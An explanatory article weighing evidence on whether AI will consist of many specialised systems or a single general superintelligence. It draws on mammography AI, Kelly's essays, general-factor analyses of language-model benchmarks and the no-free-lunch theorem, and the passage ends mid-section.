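# Specialised machine minds, the variety of AI systems and the idea of a single superintelligence

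## The claim that intelligence comes in many kinds

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ greatly in how much they can do. Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical, does one job: it scores mammograms, the X-ray images that doctors use to screen women for breast cancer, from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening finds and about half of those that appear between screening rounds. It cannot take in or produce words, so it cannot read a sentence or tell what a patient wants.

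Programs of this type are very good at their one job. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an "area under the curve" of 0.928 for one of them. This means that, given a random woman with cancer and a random woman without it, the program gives the higher score to the woman with cancer about 93 times in 100. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that used Transpara in a national screening programme with 105,934 women. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the trial's results measure the program and the radiologists together. Radiologists with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization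 on cancer screening*.

Transpara illustrates, on a small scale, the broad claim that intelligence differs in kind and not just in amount. People who make this claim tend to treat three theses as one, though each needs its own evidence.

- (a) Abilities can come apart in a machine. A system can be excellent at one kind of task and useless at another.
- (b) Engineers can choose which abilities a machine has and which it lacks.
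- (c) The future therefore holds many kinds of AI and no single general superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought.

Transpara establishes (a) for some pairs of abilities, such as reading mammograms and reading text. Other pairs may be harder to separate. Text is full of people's wishes and motives, so a machine that used language fluently but understood nothing about people would be stranger than a mammogram reader. Transpara also gives some support to (b), because its makers set out to build a mammogram reader and succeeded.

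It has almost no bearing on (c). A world with thousands of narrow programs could also contain one system that outdoes all of them, much as shops went on selling pocket calculators after every phone could do arithmetic. So (a) and (b) can both be true while (c) is false. (c) follows only if something, such as the nature of learning or cost, prevents any single system from being the best at nearly everything.

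### Models, training and benchmarks

Transpara is a neural network, which is one type of model. A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Their values start out close to random. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times. The examples are called training data. For a model that reads mammograms, they are images from women whose diagnosis is known, and a model trained only on such images has had no opportunity to learn language.

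A general model, or generalist, is a single trained model that does many unrelated kinds of task. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing. Nobody has to label that writing, because the text itself supplies the right answers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes this way of learning in its definition of general-purpose AI, along with large scale, a variety of tasks, and use as a foundation for other systems. A broadly trained model that serves as such a foundation is called a base model. Base models are expensive to make, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

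Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics problems scored by the number of correct answers.

### Capability profiles

One benchmark gives a system one score, while a capability profile lists the system's scores on each of *n* kinds of task. The two profiles below use invented scores out of 100.

| Kind of task | Even system | Spiked system |
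|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 41 | 99 |
| Reading text | 40 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 39 | 92 |
| Judging what a person wants | 38 | 1 |
| Planning a journey | 42 | 3 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

The averages are equal, but hardly anyone would treat the two systems as interchangeable. Which one ranks higher depends on how the tasks are weighted. If image recognition counts for half the total and each other task for an eighth, the spiked system wins by about 62 to 40. If judging what a person wants counts for half, the even system wins by about 39 to 25. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score for general intelligence faces this difficulty, because for every formula that yields one number, another formula about as plausible yields a very different one.

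However, a system that scores higher than another on every row comes out ahead whatever the weights. Two profiles can therefore have a definite order even if intelligence has many dimensions, which is one reason (c) does not follow from (a).

Real general models, which do many unrelated things, also have uneven profiles. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI language models on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence tests. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has many competing definitions.) Each ability was worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 represented the range and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 (2025) got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 for working memory and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57, compared with 27 for GPT-4 (2023).

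How strong a system looks in each ability depends on what it is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing it with people. They would test a system on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and report the percentage of a sample of adults that it outperforms on each. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. One profile they consider is that of a hypothetical system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

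### Three meanings of "specialised"

Some systems, such as Transpara and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, can do only one thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that self-driving car software could not submit a valid chess move even with a board held up to its cameras, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. These are specialised systems, or specialists, in the full sense, because their design or training lets them perform well only within a narrow range of tasks.

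In other cases engineers start with a general model and adapt it to one task, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on several thousand discharge letters. The model will probably write better letters, but it may get worse at some other tasks. It can still keep much of what it learned earlier, so engineers have to test it on other tasks before calling it a specialist.

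People also call a general model specialised when it is only used for one thing. A shop's customer-service assistant may be a language model with written instructions to discuss only orders and returns. The instructions don't change the model's parameters or nearly all of what it could do without them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing such a system as a whole, with its instructions and tools, because developers often keep the inner workings private and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its instructions and tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

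The number of AI products is a poor guide to the number of kinds of AI, because a hundred narrow-looking assistants may all run on one base model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would count such a model as general-purpose whatever its current use, since its definition includes systems that "can be adapted to perform" a wide range of tasks. The definition excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

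### Sloman's space of possible minds

The usual starting point for the many-kinds view is a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Ball (2022) quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds* and presents it as a plea for more systematic thinking about what a mind is. Sloman began by observing that adults differ from one another and from infants, that humans differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and that even two identical computers behave differently when they run different programs.

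From this he concluded that no single boundary separates things with minds from things without. He thought the space of possible systems contains many divisions, and expected it to have "not two but many extremes". He proposed to map it by classifying abilities, including internal ones such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, so that researchers could describe each mind by what it can and cannot do. They would then explain which mechanisms give different minds their different abilities. A capability profile is a numerical version of the first step.

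Sloman told Ball that people had largely ignored his thinking on these matters. Ball disagrees, and reports that several leading AI researchers credit the paper with a catalytic effect. Shanahan (2018) took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds*, and reads it as covering animals, extraterrestrials, every form of life that could have evolved but didn't, and all the AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and offers a proof that there are infinitely many of them. This work on possible minds supports (a), but it doesn't establish which of them anyone will build.

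### Kelly's essays

Kevin Kelly, a writer long associated with *Wired* magazine, describes human intelligence in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) as a society of intelligences that fills one small corner of what is possible. He writes that it looks general only by comparison with the other minds people have met. His example of an inhuman skill is a Facebook face-recognition program that could match a photograph to one person among some 3 billion online. He expects the most important thinking machines to be those that think what people cannot, and suggests that some scientific problems may need hundreds of different species of mind.

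In April 2017, in a longer essay for the online magazine *Backchannel*, Kelly used this view to argue against the expectation of a superhuman AI. He rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. Most technical people, he says, picture it as the philosopher Nick Bostrom graphs it in *Superintelligence* (2014), as a line rising from a small animal to a genius, like a sound level in decibels. He says it is easy to imagine such a line extending past the genius. Passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from Bostrom's book describe a machine that reaches the human baseline and later the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom also writes there that bats, calculators and chess programs already beat people in narrow domains, so his line represents general ability, not every skill.

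Kelly offers five "heresies", in this order:

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the places of several thousand acorns for years. Kelly grants that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but he expects no one AI to do so in all of them. Two centuries of industry, he notes, have not produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task.
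2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either. The human mind evolved for survival on this planet. Every designer faces trade-offs and cannot optimise all dimensions at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised agent.
3. Cost will limit the copying of human thinking in other materials. In theory any general computer can carry out any computation that another can, but the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. With real time limits the material matters. Kelly infers that very humanlike thought needs very humanlike tissue, at which point it is cheaper to make a human, "something we can do in nine months".
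4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. Temperature and speed have limits, and the limit of intelligence could lie near the human level. Kelly also finds no evidence that AI performance doubles at regular intervals, though the resources going into AI grow exponentially. He predicts a spread of new varieties, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion".
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress. Experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter, and physicists without a collider will learn nothing new about particles. Kelly's name for the opposite belief is "thinkism".

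He concludes that there will be many hundreds of new kinds of thinking, none of them general-purpose. He also says he could be wrong, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity (runaway growth of machine intelligence) is greater than zero.

Kelly argues for thesis (a) from animals and existing machines. He largely assumes (b), writing that people are already engineering AIs to excel in specific modes. His step to (c) rests mainly on the trade-off in his second heresy. In *A Taxonomy of Minds*, an earlier post on his blog *The Technium*, he had already assumed that making a mind stronger in some dimensions makes it weaker in others. But he still expected many general intelligences alongside the specialised ones, some of them superior to the human mind in many ways. In a later memo, *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), he insists on speaking of "AIs, plural". He predicts hundreds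 of species built for tasks such as driving or medical diagnosis, alongside dominant commercial systems that each combine dozens of types of intelligence.

Some AI researchers defend a related position on more technical grounds. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He may be the best human player in history, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and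 memory people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They recommend aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no skill. This is slightly at odds with (c), because such an AI is narrow only in what it has learnt so far, and its owner could go on teaching it. They answer that a system with finite capacity and computing power does worse on each task as it takes on more unrelated ones, which is the trade-off Kelly relied on in 2017.

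## Whether abilities rise and fall together, in people and in AI models

One of the oldest findings in psychology challenges Kelly's claim that intelligence is not a single dimension. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. Psychologists measure this tendency as a correlation between scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together exactly, 0 means that they show no such tendency, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. When every pair of tests in a set has a positive correlation, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

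### The general factor in people

Spearman proposed that one underlying quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, accounts for the pattern. Statistically, *g* is a general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of what different ability tests share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the research since then. The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. A person's position on the factor also predicts education, job performance and health.

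That leaves about half of the variance for everything else, including more specific abilities. In his 1993 survey of the field, the psychologist John Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

Most psychologists accept the correlations but disagree about their cause. Some hold that *g* is a real thing in the head, and that a person with more of it does better on every test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later writers proposed the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, or a particular network of brain regions.

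Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different tests can correlate even if no single process affects every test. If the mind contains 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 processes and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Process overlap theory, a modern relative of Thomson's theory, also explains the correlations by the processes that different tests share.

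In a third explanation, mutualism, abilities are separate in infancy and strengthen each other as they develop. A child who reads well learns more words, understands more of what teachers say, and so gets better at mathematics. After some years the abilities correlate, even though they had no common origin.

These accounts lead to different guesses about machines. If all abilities share one cause, an engineer who strengthens it improves them all. If different tests merely draw on some of the same processes, an engineer might build only the processes that one task requires. If abilities help each other develop, a machine can still learn one alone, though it may lose the help of the others. The human data cannot show which guess is right, because engineers do not have to copy the way people develop.

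### Abilities lost or spared alone

Some people cannot recognise faces, even those of close relatives, although they see well, read normally and know the same relatives by voice. Face blindness, or prosopagnosia, can follow a brain injury or last from childhood. Neurologists have also described a man who, after a head injury, could no longer identify most everyday objects by sight but still recognised faces. Since each ability can fail without the other, the two must depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. Face blindness alone would be weaker evidence for this, because recognising faces might simply be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage.

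Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can no longer understand grammatical sentences but can still do arithmetic. A person with a savant skill may need help with daily life yet be able to name the weekday of almost any date within seconds. Many people with such skills are autistic, and most have practised their skill a great deal. Their abilities show that exceptional performance in one area can go with poor performance in many others.

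None of this contradicts the positive manifold, because a correlation describes how the members of a group usually differ and reveals little about rare members. Suppose that scores for recognising faces and for vocabulary correlate at 0.50 among 1,000 people (an invented figure, and probably too high). If we add ten people with average vocabulary whose face recognition is four standard deviations below average, the correlation drops only to 0.46. Similarly, more expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and headlights, so the quality of these features correlates across cars, but a cut cable can disable the headlights without affecting the engine.

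The human cases therefore support thesis (a), that one ability can be present without another, for particular pairs of abilities. They are weaker evidence about whether a narrow mind can be built from scratch. A patient who can no longer recognise faces usually grew up with a complete brain, and may have learned to read and reason with the help of abilities that the injury later removed.

### How principal component analysis finds a general factor

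Researchers who look for a general factor in AI models treat the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Many use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models.

1. Put every test on the same scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so *K* tests have a total variance of *K*.
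2. Find the weights, with squares that add up to 1, that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance. This sum is the first component, and its variance divided by *K* is its share of the total.
3. Look for the next-best weighted sum that does not correlate with the first. This is the second component. Repeat until there is no variance left.

With two tests, their correlation, *r*, determines the best sum and its share of the total variance. If *r* is positive, the best sum gives both tests equal weight, as in (vision + language)/√2. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2*r*)/2, or 1 + *r*, and its share of the total is (1 + *r*)/2. If *r* is negative, the best sum is the difference (vision − language)/√2, with a share of (1 − *r*)/2.

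Four invented generalists score (20, 25), (40, 45), (60, 55) and (80, 85) on tests of vision and language. The correlation between the tests is 0.98, so the first principal component explains 99% of the variance. It gives both tests equal positive weight, and anyone who saw only these four systems would call it general ability. If two specialists with scores of (95, 5) and (5, 95) are added, the correlation falls to −0.36. The first component then explains 68% of the variance and measures how much better a system is at vision than at language. General ability becomes the second component, which explains the other 32%.

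| Sample | Correlation | First component | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four generalists | 0.98 | vision + language | 99% |
| Four generalists and two specialists | −0.36 | vision − language | 68% |
| 100 generalists and two specialists | 0.83 | vision + language | 91% |

The last row uses 25 copies of each generalist. Only the mix of systems in the sample changed between the rows, not the systems themselves, yet this was enough to weaken the general factor, remove it from first place or bring it back. Studies of people can at least sample from a natural population, but AI has none, because the mix of systems depends on what companies and researchers have chosen to build and which of those systems somebody chose to test.

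Almost all the models in the studies below are language models that developers built to be general, and the rules for inclusion often guarantee this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, analysed only models with at least eight benchmark scores, and Krakauer's main calculation uses only models with scores on all five of its benchmarks. A mammogram reader such as Transpara cannot answer chemistry questions or write code, so it has no scores and is left out. A general factor in such a sample therefore describes how general models differ from one another, and can't show that a good specialist is impossible.

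Systems can also have very uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor. If three systems score 60, 70 and 80 on vision and 10, 20 and 30 on language, the correlation between the two abilities is exactly 1, but each system is far better at vision than at language.

### Studies of language models

The first large study of this kind was *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, who analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes fluid intelligence as the capacity to solve new problems independently of earlier knowledge. Psychologists distinguish it from crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has learned. Ilić and Gignac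 found little evidence of fluid intelligence and preferred to call the factor general achievement rather than intelligence. The distinction matters because models trained on much the same enormous collection of text could do well on many tests simply by having learned the material for all of them.

Epoch AI used a wider range of benchmarks and compared how pairs of them rank the models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

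The other analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), used principal components. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores, and its largest weights, on benchmarks ranging from graduate-level science to programming, were positive. The second, much weaker component had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights on some benchmarks of video understanding and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest. The statistical support for this component was borderline, but Epoch AI thought it fitted Anthropic's known interest in models that write software and act on their own.

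Epoch AI used parallel analysis to decide which components to keep. In this method, the analyst generates random data of the same size as the real table of scores and measures how large its components are. The analyst then keeps only the components of the real data that are larger than those produced by chance.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied the same check to 156 language models and 10 benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a method closely related to principal component analysis and designed to separate what tests share from what is specific to each. They kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks depended strongly on it.

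They then tested ten recent models on tasks adapted from clinical tests and found an exception, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a 3-by-3 pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and a combined score for all of the clinical tasks correlated with the same average at 0.86. But the puzzles are a standard test of fluid intelligence in people, so a general factor would be expected to predict scores on them.

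The models also did better when the puzzle patterns came as text than as images, whereas people did worse. Human accuracy was about 81% on the images, a figure Haznitrama and colleagues took from earlier work, and 43 to 44% on the text version, which they tested on small groups of nine. Scores on the two versions would therefore be less closely correlated in a sample that mixed people with language models than in a sample of either alone.

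### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer studied how the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

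Part of that 90% reflects improvement over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks even if those correlations are weak among models of the same age. A psychologist who tested people aged 3 to 30 together would get a similar result. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark and repeated the calculation. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all of the correlations were still positive, so progress over time does not fully explain the general factor.

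He also divided the models into four periods. For this he left out the graduate-level science benchmark and used the other four.

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer explains the decline by suggesting that developers first followed one approach, larger networks and more data, and then began to specialise. In the last period some companies trained models to reason at length before answering, while others did not. This is plausible, but the fall to 64% is based on only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, whatever tests are used, and Krakauer says he could not apply parallel analysis to them. The earlier periods include almost as few models. Some of the decline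 may also come from old benchmarks becoming too easy. As the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly accidental, which weakens its correlation with other benchmarks.

When he added the models to a single pool in order of release, the first component of the four-benchmark set always explained more than 90% of the variance. This result is steadier but less sensitive, because the old models stay in the pool and keep the overall spread large.

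Another of Krakauer's findings bears on Kelly's idea that gaining strength in one dimension means losing it in another. He subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and calculated the correlations among the remainders. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models trade some abilities for others, such as code for knowledge.

The arithmetic of the method would produce much the same average correlation without any such trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so a model's leftovers must add up to roughly zero, and a model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must score below it on others. For five tests with equally large leftovers, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4. With two tests, as in the example of vision and language, the leftovers are always exact opposites.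 The arithmetic does not explain which benchmarks had leftovers that rose and fell together. Competition mathematics was positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests that there are at least some groupings below the general factor.

### One factor against several

Other researchers have asked directly whether one factor is enough. In a study earlier than the one described above, Burnell and other colleagues found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), by Maimon and colleagues, reports eight factors from an analysis of 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

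Those counts come from Zhu (2026). *One Capability or Many?* points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. Maimon and colleagues used a fixed size cutoff and a rule about the total variance explained, and such rules tend to keep more factors than parallel analysis does.

Zhu compared two ways of answering the question, using the same data from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations (each is one model at one setting, such as more or less time to reason) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitated paid professional work or tasks with many steps, and Zhu wanted to know whether they measured anything the other eight did not. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

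In the first test, parallel analysis kept one factor, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a second. In the second test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, once with a simple average and once with three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would easily produce. Three factors also did better on most of the other eight benchmarks. However, this advantage held only for simple linear prediction methods and reversed for methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

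Both answers can be right. Parallel analysis counts a second factor only if it stands out clearly from noise, which is difficult with only 96 configurations, several of them versions of the same model. Failing to find a second factor in a sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Zhu concludes that the benchmarks mostly measure a general factor, but that a single number still misses some structure.

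Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied a much larger sample of more than 4,000 open models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They used answers to individual questions from six benchmarks to compare six possible structures. These included a single general factor, a separate factor for each benchmark, and a combination in which every question depends on both the general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark.

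The researchers preferred the combination, which predicted held-back answers better than a single factor did. A model with separate, unrelated factors predicted them about as well as the combination but could not account for the correlations between benchmarks. Still, the benchmark labels were an imperfect guide to the structure below the general factor, because some of the flexible models fitted well even after the researchers shuffled the questions among benchmarks.

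Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters. Most of the specific factors hardly depended on size, and the main exception was the factor for the broad knowledge benchmark. The factor for following instructions depended mainly on tuning. The kind of tuning that raised it was also associated with lower scores on the factor for a benchmark of "soft reasoning", though that link was much less stable. This may be a real trade-off, but contributors to the leaderboard chose how to tune their own models, so other differences between the models could also have produced it. A great many entries are also modified copies of a few base models.

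The general factor in AI models may reflect their size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often a stand-in for model size. When he accounted for size separately in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. According to Zhu, Ilić and Gignac had already found a correlation of about 0.6 between their general factor and the number of parameters.

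The general factor mostly measures model size. Whether that makes it an illusion depends on what we want to know. Size is not an ability, so the factor is little help in learning what a model can do. But the result comes close to confirming that abilities rise together, because many scores went up at once when developers made models larger.

The ADeLe Team, a group that rates how much of each ability a test question demands, rejects this approach for AI. They argue that factor analysis needs a stable population and a wide range of tests, and that AI provides neither. If every model of one generation has an ability, or if none has it, the models don't differ in that ability and the analysis cannot detect it. For example, GPT-5 scored 0 for storing new long-term memories in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. If all language models score 0, this serious gap will not show up as a factor.

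One approach to testing language models is to define 18 abilities in advance, from attention to knowledge of particular sciences. Researchers rate how much each question demands of each ability, then estimate how well a model copes at each level of demand. In tests with 15 language models, they used these ratings to predict success on kinds of task that the predictor had not seen. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 73 to 85 times in 100, depending on the model. This is useful for judging what a model can do, but it doesn't show that the 18 abilities vary independently, because the researchers chose the list in advance and its entries could still be closely linked.

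### Why the percentages differ

The shares of variance reported for the first factor run from about half to 90%, and much of that range comes from how they were calculated, most directly from the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component takes (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. With *r* at 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 51% for forty. Epoch AI used far more benchmarks than Krakauer's five, so its share would probably have been lower even if the typical correlation had been the same. Its benchmarks were also more varied and included video and computer use.

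How far apart the models were released also affects the correlations. As Epoch AI notes about its own, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, while benchmarks that cover only recent models can differ more in how they rank them. Zhu found that adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error included no drop at all. Removing near-duplicates, by keeping only one configuration of each model, raised the share before adjustment by almost 16 points, to 90.2%.

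Finally, the percentages can be shares of different totals. In Zhu's data, the first principal component accounted for 79% of all the variance. His figure of 74.5% is a share of only the variance that the benchmarks have in common, in an analysis with three factors. With one factor, that share would have been 100% by definition.

For these reasons, the gap between Krakauer's 90% and the 40 to 60% for people does not show that AI models have more general intelligence than humans, or a more unified kind. The human studies use more tests, and the models, unlike the people, are successive generations of a product that companies keep improving. The model studies do agree that benchmark scores correlate positively and that one dimension accounts for about half or more of the differences between general models.

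### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two readings of that agreement. In the "deep" reading, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve the model at everything by raising that ability. In the "contingent" reading, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, but they rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund all of that work at the same time.

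Both readings predict a strong first component. A table of benchmark scores can show that a company's new model is better at law and chemistry, but not whether the company had to work on each separately. The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after training on fairly unselected text from the web.

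Epoch AI considers its "Claudiness" component slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, and its 2024 and 2025 models were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, since there would be less reason for it if improving one ability improved all the others. But the spending is not conclusive either, because training on one kind of task might still improve performance on many others.

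The connection with size has two possible explanations. A larger network may have more of some general power of thought, or it may absorb more of a collection of text that covers law, chemistry, programming and thousands of other subjects, and so improve at each one separately. The effect of tuning in the study by Hardy and colleagues is harder to explain by a general power alone, since it changed the instruction-following score without raising the others. Both explanations could easily be partly right, with some abilities closely linked and others nearly independent.

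The contingent reading supports thesis (c) less than those who expect many kinds of AI might hope, because even if abilities are separate, a company with enough money can still train one model in all of them. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this and expects general improvement to continue as long as investment does, with each gain costing extra. A single system that leads in everything would be more expensive to reach under the contingent reading than under the deep one, so specialists might be a better bargain for many buyers.

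To tell the readings apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. If they do, models are gaining something that nobody trained for separately; if not, the general dimension probably reflects what developers chose to work on. The low correlation for visual puzzles is an example of the second result, though it is based on very few models. A good test is hard to arrange because companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks a model was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which biases the available set towards abilities that lag behind.

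Training experiments avoid most of these problems. A researcher can take two identical models, train one further on a single ability, and test both on everything else. The deep reading predicts that the further-trained model's other scores will also rise, while the contingent reading predicts that they will stay the same, or fall if the new skill displaces old ones.

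## What theory says about specialised and general learners

Some researchers think mathematics already rules out a learner that is good at everything. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a 1990s result that people often take as proof that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method. If they were right, the theorem would strongly support thesis (c), the claim that the future holds many kinds of AI and no single superintelligence, even without evidence from trained models.

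### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version, which concerns search. A search algorithm looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape by testing one point after another. If the numbers of points and possible heights are finite, the number of possible landscapes is also finite, though enormous. They showed that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all these landscapes, so an algorithm that heads uphill does no better on average than one that heads downhill or tests points at random.

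Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses the result in terms of expected performance:

Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*)

Both sums run over every possible problem *f*. *A* and *B* are the two algorithms, *m* is the number of different points each has tested, Φ is any score based on the heights found there, and E is the expected value.

Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning from examples in 1996. In that version, the learner receives the right answers for some inputs, and Φ is its error on the inputs it has not seen. If every possible problem is equally likely and errors are counted in certain common ways, all learning algorithms have the same expected error.

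A small example shows why. Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either poisonous or harmless, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of the first two and has to guess the third. One rule is to repeat the second label, and another is to guess the opposite.

| True labels | "Repeat the second" | "Say the opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
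| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 |

No rule can do better than this. Whatever the first two labels are, exactly two of the eight labellings fit them. The third mushroom is poisonous in one and harmless in the other, so any guess about it is right in exactly one of the two. There are four possible pairs of first labels, so every rule is right in exactly four of the eight labellings.

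### Why real tasks are different

The usual reply is that real tasks are not all equally likely. Mushrooms from one patch often belong to one species, so they are often all poisonous or all harmless. Suppose that each of these two labellings has a probability of 40%, and the other six share the remaining 20% equally. The rule that repeats the second label is then right about 87% of the time, and the opposite rule about 13%.

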